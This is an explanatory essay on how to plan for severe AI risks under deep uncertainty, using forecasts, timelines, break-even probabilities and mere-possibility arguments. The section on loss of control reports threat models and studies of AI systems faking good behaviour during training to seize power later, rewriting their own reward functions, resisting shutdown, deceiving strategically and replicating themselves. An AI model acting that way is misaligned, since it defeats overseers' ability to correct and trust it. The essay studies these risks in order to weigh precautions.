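# Planning for AI risks without claiming they are likely

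## Risks whose occurrence and date are both uncertain

Planning for severe AI risks means deciding what to do now about harms that have not happened. People in the field worry, for example, that AI systems more capable than humans will escape human control, that a hostile state will steal such a system, or that AI will leave half the workforce permanently unemployable. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate how often such harms occur. They may never occur, or they may occur before anyone has built a defence.

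Waiting for certainty is a problem because defences take time to put in place. A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to act until the measure works, and for a law, a treaty or a secure data centre it can be years. Suppose a government is considering a defence with a lead time of three years. If the harm is ten years away, the government can start now or somewhat later. If the harm is two years away, the government is already late, though a half-built defence may still be worth something. If the harm never comes, taxpayers have paid for a defence they did not use. The government has to choose without knowing which case it is in, and so does an AI laboratory deciding how much to spend on protecting its next model.

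People can be sure whether something will happen but unsure when, or the reverse. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large clusters of AI chips. Lambert does not expect this to produce general superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at practically everything. Other forecasters have little doubt that such AI will come but are very unsure when.

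### Known odds and deep uncertainty

A fair die has six equally likely faces, so the chance of a six is one in six, and 600 throws will give about 100 sixes. A car insurer cannot calculate the chance of a crash this way, but it has the accident records of many drivers. From these it can estimate roughly how many customers will crash next year, though not which ones, and that is enough to set a premium. In both cases, planning mostly means multiplying the probability of the loss by its size and comparing the result with the cost of protection.

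Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the value of outcomes. The first two parts of that definition follow Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a summary of work at the American research organisation RAND. One of their cases is terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a federal guarantee to bring them back. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money or save it.

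Whether the guarantee would be a net cost depended on how often very large attacks would happen and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners. Nobody could predict that payment. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed it would be zero and concluded that the guarantee would be a net cost. The RAND analysts tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100%, along with thousands of combinations of other assumptions. They found that almost any figure above zero would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion, so the assumption of zero decided the result even though it looks like a cautious default.

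AI forecasters can also disagree without a record of past cases to settle the matter, as accident records would for two insurers. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over AI research and make better AI systems, which do the research better still, all on a fixed stock of chips. If the loop runs long enough before it fizzles out, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about how to model AI progress.

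Both men can still give numbers and reasons for them, so deep uncertainty is far from total ignorance. But there is no method that everyone accepts for getting from the evidence to the probability. Lempert and colleagues write that when people in this position plan from a single prediction anyway, they tend either to argue over the prediction and never get to the plan, or to settle on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

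### Forecasts, scenarios and calibration

A forecast is a statement of how probable an event is, or of when it is expected. A scenario is a course of events described for planning, and it need not include a claim about its probability. Staff can rehearse a fire on the third floor to find out whether the doors open, without thinking that such a fire is coming. Events can support a forecast or count against it, whereas a scenario is useful if working through it exposes a weakness that the planners had missed. Lempert and colleagues point out that a handful of scenarios chosen to represent a huge range of futures can look arbitrary or biased.

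The best-known AI scenario is also partly a forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe period by period how superhuman AI might arrive, with two alternative endings. They call the story one of many possible futures, but also say they aimed for predictive accuracy. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wrote it because many people said an AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. The year in the title was their single most likely year at publication, but their medians were later, as they clarified in a note added in November 2025.

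Forecasters' probabilities are more useful if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 different events and about 10 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 25 happen, the stated probabilities were much too low, and if only 2 happen, they were too high. A single event is very little evidence of calibration, since events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five.

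A mathematical result from 2026 is a good example of this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, about fourteen years before the deadline, an AI solved one of the problems in 88 hours, as Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. This reflects badly on the experts who gave 30%, but we would need their answers to many other questions to call them miscalibrated.

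Researchers have checked near-term forecasts across many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about AI and several other dangers, which 169 people answered in 2022. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, did about equally well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored AI forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters greatly underestimated the pace, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Neither study can test a forecast of the year in which AI transforms the world, because that can happen at most once.

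### How wide the timelines are

A person's AI "timelines" are a forecast, best given as a distribution, of when a named milestone in AI will arrive. The milestone is often transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. But authors define the milestone differently, and much apparent disagreement comes from comparing dates for different things. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes when a system gains a particular ability from when it affects the physical world, and both from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A planner may care most about the point of no return, which could come before or after the forecast milestone.

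Several of the most recent forecasts come from people who had just changed their minds. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, alongside the one Kokotajlo held at the time. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The same month, Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, dropped that view, largely because of what AI had done in mathematics. Patel also interviewed Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

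| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
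| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Peak 2028; median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 | Forethought |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would sooner rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
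| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Patel |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Patel |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |

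A forecaster's median is the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Their 80% interval runs from the date by which they give arrival a 10% chance to the date by which they give it a 90% chance. Ord's runs from about 2029 to about 2126, and he still gives a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it.

Differences in wording account for some of the spread. The survey's 2047 date is for machines that can do every task, and researchers who were asked about "full automation" gave substantially different dates. The survey is also three years old. But people disagree about identical milestones too. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Across all the questions that Murphy and colleagues asked their panel, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and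 half from each expert's own uncertainty. So a planner who knew which expert to trust would still face much of the spread.

The forecasts also change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, and the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident". Then METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters estimated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times.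 Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

The forecasters revised their dates at once, but they could not establish why the model had been wrong. Their methods for estimating when the automated researcher will arrive now give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. A planner should probably take the November figures seriously as the best-informed of the early forecasts, but also remember how confident the same group felt three months before.

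Two of the November forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. The date therefore depends partly on the people planning for it, unlike the date of an earthquake. The table also does not give the probability of a catastrophe. AI could reach every milestone in it and do little harm, or do great harm before reaching them.

### What a single year leaves out

News reports, and often forecasters themselves, reduce distributions like these to a single year. Kokotajlo's distribution of March 2026 peaks in 2028, so that year is in one sense the forecast, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, about four years away at the time. Ord objects that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five. Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance of arrival within one year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years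 off. Neither the peak nor the median conveys the distribution's long tail on the late side.

Reducing the distribution to a single date loses even more information that matters for planning. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A planner who wants a single answer would pick the next term because it is the most likely, but would then have a 28% chance of being too late and a 37% chance of having prepared for a world that has since changed, with other leaders, other leading companies and perhaps other technology. If work on the defence with a three-year lead time had begun in early 2026, then on Kokotajlo's numbers the AI had somewhat more than a one in four chance of arriving first, which a planner could not work out from "2030" alone.

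Forecasting a single year also makes people seem to disagree when they do not. One person may say that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but these claims are compatible, and Ord believes both.

### Two wrong inferences

A harm can be worth preparing for even when nobody can show that it is likely. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts agree that it may well not erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. The mayor is right that an eruption is unlikely but is still being reckless, because whether the town needs an evacuation plan depends on more than the odds. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is more defensible, but for AI it will probably not clear until events are already under way, when only blunt and hurried responses remain. The AI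 Futures Project went from "somewhat more confident" to a drastic revision in under three months, and few laws or treaties can be prepared that quickly.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an event is likely because there is a good case for preparing for it. Most people who insure a house against fire don't expect it to burn down. Mowshowitz thinks an automated AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he wants plans that could cope with one. But he worries that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and he says a plan that fails if AI takes longer is also a bad plan. Erdil puts the probability at about 20% and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, yet they agree that the world needs a plan that makes sense. A plan would be worth having at either probability, so their agreement is not evidence of which is closer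 to the truth.

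## When a possibility is enough to justify preparing

People often plan on an assumption that they do not believe. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes an owner deciding whether to do a large building project all at once or in two stages, when each subcontractor can give only a range of prices. To be safe, the owner assumes that every bill will be at the top of its range and checks whether there is enough money. Most people would call this sensible, even though the owner would guess a lower figure if offered a bet on the total.

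### Acceptance and belief

Acceptance means taking a proposition as a premise for planning, whether or not one believes it. Belief follows the evidence, and people do not choose it. But a homeowner can decide to budget for a plumber's maximum charge without believing the plumber will charge that much. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who developed the distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), defined acceptance as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so. He asked whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors cannot help believing or what they have decided to accept.

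In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter explains that Bratman and Cohen both think people can accept a proposition for practical reasons and in one setting only, and that accepting it implies no particular confidence that it is true. A lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent while believing, on the evidence, that he is guilty, and she need not accept his innocence outside court. Bratman and Cohen differ over premises that people do believe. Cohen counts anything a person uses as a premise as accepted. Bratman thinks beliefs guide us by default, and that we accept something only when we stop them from doing so. Cohen's account suits a planning team better, because everyone on the team can accept that a spy will steal the laboratory's model, even if some believe it and others think it far-fetched.

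The owner accepts the high bills because running out of money halfway would be much worse than a delay. Bratman gives other reasons for accepting what one does not believe. People who have to cooperate need shared premises, and some planning cannot start without a premise. A soldier who doubts he will survive the day still assumes he will when he plans his tour of the battlefield, because he could not plan the day otherwise.

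Soter adds that acceptance takes effort, because people fall back on their underlying belief when they are distracted. A laboratory whose staff privately think theft is improbable should therefore probably write the accepted premise into its procedures rather than trust everyone to remember it.

### What "possible", "plausible" and "likely" commit a speaker to

People can accept any premise, so a planner needs a way to say how seriously to take each one. The usual words for this commit a speaker to quite different claims.

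| Claim about a harm | What the speaker has to defend | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | The harm is consistent with what we know | A conflict with something we know |
| It cannot be ruled out | Nobody has found such a conflict so far | A conflict that the speaker overlooked |
| It is plausible | Some evidence points towards the harm | Proof that the evidence is worthless or points the other way |
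| It is likely | The harm has a high probability, in ordinary use above a half | Good reason to put the probability lower |

Calling an event "possible" is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has ruled it out, if the speaker means that somebody has shown it to be consistent with background knowledge. The philosopher Gregor Betz insists on this distinction in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016). In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took its range of possible sea-level rise entirely from climate models, which did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. No model had established that the sea could rise further than that, but nobody had ruled it out either. Betz calls it a fallacy to treat such unestablished possibilities as impossible. He also notes in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) that establishing a possibility does not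 show that the event will happen.

It is easy to say truthfully that a danger "cannot be ruled out". Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people worried that it would produce tiny black holes that would grow and consume the Earth. A safety group answered that no consistent physical theory allows such black holes to be stable and to draw in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but points out that the group could reject only the theories that someone had thought of. A careful speaker might therefore still say that the collider destroying the Earth "cannot be ruled out". In 2025, the AI company Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous ability. That can be a good reason to act, but the phrase alone does not distinguish Anthropic's case from the collider's.

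"Plausible" is ambiguous. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use it to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, and state that it is not a probability estimate. They also cite risk analysts who define it partly in terms of likelihood. Anyone who uses the word should say which meaning they intend. Someone who gives a harm a 10% chance can call it possible, and perhaps plausible, but should not call it likely.

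### The break-even probability

Whether a harm is worth preparing for depends on how probable it is, what the preparation costs, and how much the preparation would help. Suppose a preparation costs C, which the planner pays whether or not the harm occurs. The harm has probability p and would cause a loss of L, and the preparation would avert a fraction e of that loss.

Without the preparation, the expected loss is pL. With it, the planner pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Preparing is the better choice if

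C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which the preparation is worth its cost. If C = 1, e = 0.4 and L = 100, the break-even probability is 1/40, or 2.5%.

Someone who puts the probability of the harm at 10% faces an average loss of 10 by doing nothing. Preparing lowers the average loss to 7, which is 1 for the preparation plus 10% of the remaining loss of 60. This person should therefore prepare, even while expecting that the harm will not happen and the preparation will go unused. At a probability of 1%, the person should not prepare, because the average loss is 1 without preparation and 1.6 with it.

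The break-even probability depends heavily on how well the measure works. If the measure averts 4% of the loss instead of 40%, the break-even probability rises to 25%. If it averts only 1%, the break-even probability is 100%, so the measure would barely justify its expense even if the harm were certain. Two people who seem to disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe may therefore disagree about whether the proposed law or safeguard would do anything.

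The rule is simple, but it leaves some things out. It requires cost and loss to be in the same unit, which is awkward when one is money and the other is lives. It treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1, but someone who could never recover from losing 100 would reasonably prepare at a lower probability than the rule requires. It also compares preparing only with doing nothing, when the same money might do more good against another danger or if spent next year.

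### Whether every plan hides a probability

In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, the philosopher Fabio Paglieri doubts that we need acceptance to explain people like the owner of the building project, and redescribes the case using only beliefs and desires. The owner believes that top-of-range bills are unlikely but possible and that they would cause serious financial trouble, which the owner wants to avoid. The caution would not look sensible if the owner didn't think such bills were possible. A critic of AI planning can likewise argue that planners who claim merely to "accept" that an AI might escape control must think it has some chance of happening, so they should say what the chance is.

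The critic is right about any preparation whose only purpose is to reduce a loss. With the figures above, someone who prepares for that reason is committed to a probability of harm above 2.5%, even if they call the premise "accepted". But this claim is much weaker than saying the harm is likely, and people who put the probability at 3%, 10% and 60% can all agree with it.

If someone accepts the estimates of cost, loss and effectiveness, has no better use for the money and still refuses to prepare, they are treating the probability as below 2.5%. That assumption needs a defence as much as a higher estimate would, although people rarely ask for one. The agencies that assumed Congress would pay no compensation after a terrorist attack were in this position.

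The bound is lower when a preparation has other benefits. Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of whether AI systems can persuade people, or copy themselves to other computers, also help against humans who misuse AI. If those benefits justify the full cost of the tests, a planner can run them without claiming anything about the probability that an AI escapes control. Other preparations take so little time or money that the bound hardly matters. The soldier's planning takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing even if he thinks he will probably be killed.

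In general, though, a planner has to make some claim about probability. If a plan breaks even at a 2.5% chance of harm, a critic who puts the chance at one in a million has a real objection to it. The planner then has to give reasons for a higher figure or find a cheaper or more effective measure. It is hard to know whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the planner only needs to show that it is above the break-even point.

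### Pascal's mugging

The planner could also answer the critic by assuming a bigger loss. If the loss is a trillion instead of 100, the break-even probability falls from 2.5% to one in 400 billion. Nobody can tell a one in 400 billion chance from one a thousand times smaller, so whoever imagines the largest loss wins the argument.

Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom retold with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward a quadrillion times as valuable. You are almost sure the stranger is lying. But if the chance that the stranger will keep the promise is greater than one in a quadrillion, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If you reply that the chance is smaller than that, the stranger can raise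 the offer.

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of something comparably final. Munthe (2019) observes in *The Black Hole Challenge* that there seem to be "virtually unlimited reasons" to study and counter each one. By this reasoning, we should drop every other project and give everything to a single risk. But the same reasoning applies to the next existential risk, and we cannot give everything to both.

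Diminishing returns solve part of the problem. A planner should apply the break-even rule to each extra unit of spending, and later units usually avert less. With a loss of 100 and a probability of 10%, each unit has to avert at least 10% of the loss to be worth its cost. If the first unit averts 40%, the second 15% and the third 5%, the planner stops after two. But if the loss is a trillion, the third unit easily passes, and so do thousands more. The planner then has to distrust the inputs, because a probability with no evidence behind it should not decide a plan just because it is multiplied by an enormous loss.

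Not all concern about AI catastrophe can be dismissed as a Pascal's mugging. The worked example used a probability of 10% and a loss only a hundred times the cost, and people insure against risks like that. The comparison does fit an advocate who concedes that the probability is tiny, has no evidence for it, and relies on the number of future people who would otherwise have lived.

### Arguments from mere possibility

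The same trouble arises in arguments without numbers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson wrote about it when people were worrying that nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices, would lead to mind control or to machines that replace humanity. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have some consequence. The consequence can be bad or good. Someone could argue against developing nanotechnology because it could lead to mind control, or for developing it because it could clear people's arteries.

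A mere possibility is sometimes enough to justify a precaution. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think that it is, but he should obviously listen. It is much less persuasive to argue that research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ should stop because they could turn out to be toxic after years of use. The devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. Under the break-even rule, almost any probability is enough in the pistol case because the visitor loses almost nothing by putting it down, whereas stopping the research could sacrifice a great deal.

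People can make an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments. Hansson notes that almost any action, or even doing nothing, could start a social conflict that ends in a war. People therefore tend to consider only the possibilities that someone has happened to mention, or to pick the ones that support what they already thought. Hansson proposes two tests to prevent this.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite possibility that is at least as plausible and at least as important. For example, the possibility that insect-sized flying robots could be used as weapons is an argument against developing them, but they could also gather intelligence, which is an argument in favour if reliable intelligence makes war less likely. The test does not require probabilities, because a possibility also counts as "at least as plausible" when nobody can tell which of the two is more plausible.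 In Pascal's mugging, the opposite possibility is that some equally strange being will punish you for paying muggers.

The test of alternative causes is to check whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology would divide people who have it from people who do not. Hansson answers that any useful new technology can be expected to do this, including those we would develop instead, so it is a weak argument against nanotechnology in particular. The same answer applies to the same complaint about AI, unless critics can show that AI would divide people more than other technologies do.

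A precaution can also cause harm. Suppose somebody argues that the most advanced AI laboratory should stop training new models because the next one might escape human control. An opponent replies that a less careful laboratory might then take the lead, and its model might escape. If these possibilities are equally plausible, they cancel out, and neither is a reason to stop or to continue. Betz considers such arguments weak and preliminary, because more elaborate reasoning will replace them. That seems right, since the two possibilities are no longer equally plausible if the leading laboratory has much better security than its rivals or is two years ahead of them.

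When planners have rough numbers, they can add a precaution's expected harm to its cost. Suppose the precaution in the earlier example also has a 4% chance of causing a separate loss of 100. Its expected cost rises from 1 to 5, and the break-even probability rises from 2.5% to 12.5%. The person who puts the probability of the original harm at 10% should no longer take the precaution.

### Which possibilities deserve a plan

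From all this we can put together a short set of tests for a possible harm:

1. Somebody can describe a causal path from the present to the harm, step by step.
2. The path is consistent with what we know.
3. There is some evidence for the steps, beyond the fact that nobody has disproved them.
4. Some measure would help enough to matter, and does not create an equally plausible harm of its own.

The collider worry fails because nobody has described a path to harm that fits known physics. The mugger has a story but no evidence for it. If no measure could reduce a harm, e = 0, and no probability is high enough to justify spending money on defence.

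A causal path is useful because people can check its steps. A vivid story can make the harm seem more probable, but each added step makes the whole story less probable, unless that step was certain anyway. A computer model's result also doesn't establish by itself that something is possible. Betz warns that climate, energy and economic models all contain assumptions their makers know to be false, so a result can come from those assumptions rather than from anything that could happen. The same caution applies to models that forecast AI progress.

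A harm that fails the tests may still be possible. Someone applying them in 2001 to a larger rise in sea level might have found that no model produced it, and the right response would have been to study ice sheets. A harm with a clear path but little evidence may be worth a cheap investigation, even when it is not worth an expensive defence. But investigations also take attention, which is limited. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* describes how speculative scenarios took up much of the attention in the ethics of brain science while problems in treating actual patients remained unsolved.

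### Loss of control of AI

An October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues provides most of what we need to apply these tests to the fear that AI will escape human control. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They focus on systems that actively gain power and resist correction without anyone intending it. They leave out gradual loss of control, where people hand AI more and more decisions until they can no longer supervise them.

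Several researchers have described how an AI system could come to seize power. In the version that Uuk and colleagues attribute to Ajeya Cotra, developers train a system by rewarding good behaviour, and the system learns that it is in training. It behaves well to win trust and be deployed, then later seizes power so that it can set its own rewards. Other researchers add that resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a system need not have an unusual goal to seek them. Nobody has demonstrated the whole path or shown that it conflicts with what we know about AI systems.

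To judge the evidence for the steps, the reviewers took eight properties that such accounts rely on and assessed 19 empirical studies of them. Some studies covered more than one property, which made 25 assessments. Three of the authors independently scored each assessment on three kinds of validity:

- construct validity, or whether the study measured the property it claimed to measure;
- content validity, or whether it covered all the important aspects of that property;
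- external validity, or whether the result would hold in real use.

The reviewers decided by majority whether each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" score counted as "speculative" evidence. A study with at least two "reasonable" scores and no "insufficient" ones made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its result. The remaining studies made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The reviewers then graded each property on the balance of evidence across its studies, or as "speculative" if the studies contradicted each other about equally. They also worked out what stricter and more generous scorers might have concluded.

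| Property | Studies for / against | Grade | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: making and carrying out plans independently | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: creating and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: pursuing a wrong goal that worked well in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
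| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the reward used for training | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
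| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to achieve some end | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The studies are more informative than the grades. In one experiment on reward hacking, researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some models later rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training meant to make the models harmless did not eliminate it. In a study of self-preservation, 16 models faced the threat of shutdown in invented crises, and many acted to prevent it. The researchers had designed the crises so that a harmful act was the only way for the model to protect its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

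No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. The reviewers doubt that studies of the most dangerous properties ever could, because a responsible researcher cannot let a model escape to see whether it would. They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", by which they mean that there is supporting evidence but it has serious limitations. They say the term does not mean that the risk is unlikely.

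The grading is rough. All three scorers agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and two agreed on all but one of the rest. But nearly 79% of their ratings were the middle one, so they would often have agreed by chance. One standard measure of agreement beyond chance gives 0.24, where 1 is perfect, while another that suits such lopsided ratings gives 0.67. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. They acknowledge this and note that, even so, no grade was above "weakly plausible".

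Another, more basic objection to the overall verdict is that the reviewers treat the properties as necessary for loss of control, yet grade one of them, situational awareness, "weakly implausible". If a necessary step is implausible, the whole path is too. Uuk and colleagues avoid this problem by not calculating an overall grade. Their "weakly plausible" describes the evidence across the properties, and they say that no validated model shows how the properties combine. A better reply is that the studies tested systems available up to mid-2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since. The lack of an ability in those systems is poor evidence that the systems of December 2026 lack it. Situational awareness is also the only property whose verdict a more generous scorer would reverse. So loss of control passes the test of having some evidence for its steps, but not by a wide margin.

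Uuk and colleagues argue that even a weakly plausible risk warrants sustained attention, because the harm could be irreversible and better research can improve the evidence. They recommend more realistic evaluations, independent evaluators, and systems for monitoring AI in use and reporting incidents. They do not want regulators to neglect risks with stronger evidence, and they concede that monitoring may fail in the worst cases, where people might not detect the incident or be able to recover from it.

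Their argument works for these measures mainly because the burden is small compared with the possible loss, so the break-even probability is low. The measures' possible harms are also modest, mainly that regulators spend money and attention on the wrong danger. However, weak plausibility does not establish the actual probability, p, and an evaluation averts harm only if somebody acts on it. A proposal to halt AI development on the same evidence would be much harder to defend, because a halt could delay medical advances or let a less careful developer take the lead, and its supporters would have to show that loss of control is probable enough to outweigh both.

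## What probability estimates of AI risk can and cannot support

To use the break-even rule, a planner needs some reason to think the probability of the harm is above the threshold. Experts have published plenty of estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If a measure breaks even at 2.5%, as in the earlier example, only the second estimate is high enough to justify it, so it matters where such estimates come from and whether anyone can check them.

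### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that if a government restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, it has to be able to explain why. A probability alone does not explain the restriction. If two people told you that aliens had an 80% chance of landing in the next ten years, you would ask for their evidence.

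In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgement.

Past cases help forecasters estimate the probability of an event only if they resemble it. Forecasters call a set of such cases a reference class. A car insurer can use data on drivers in the same city, and a different choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics, where a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution,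 and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The choice of reference class can decide the probability estimate. Scott Alexander gives two examples in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. No major invention since agriculture has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species has arisen and wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

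A good theory can support a probability estimate for an event that has never happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI risk. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

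People often fill the gap by multiplying guesses. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, put the chance of AI takeover at about 1% by multiplying the chances of five steps: 95% that we build human-level AI, 65% that we make it into powerful agents, 20% that these have the wrong goals, 50% that they are able to take over, and 15% that no well-behaved AI stops them. Someone slightly more pessimistic could give the last three steps 40%, 75% and 30%, and get 5.6%. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of a 2.5% threshold, and neither person could prove the other wrong.

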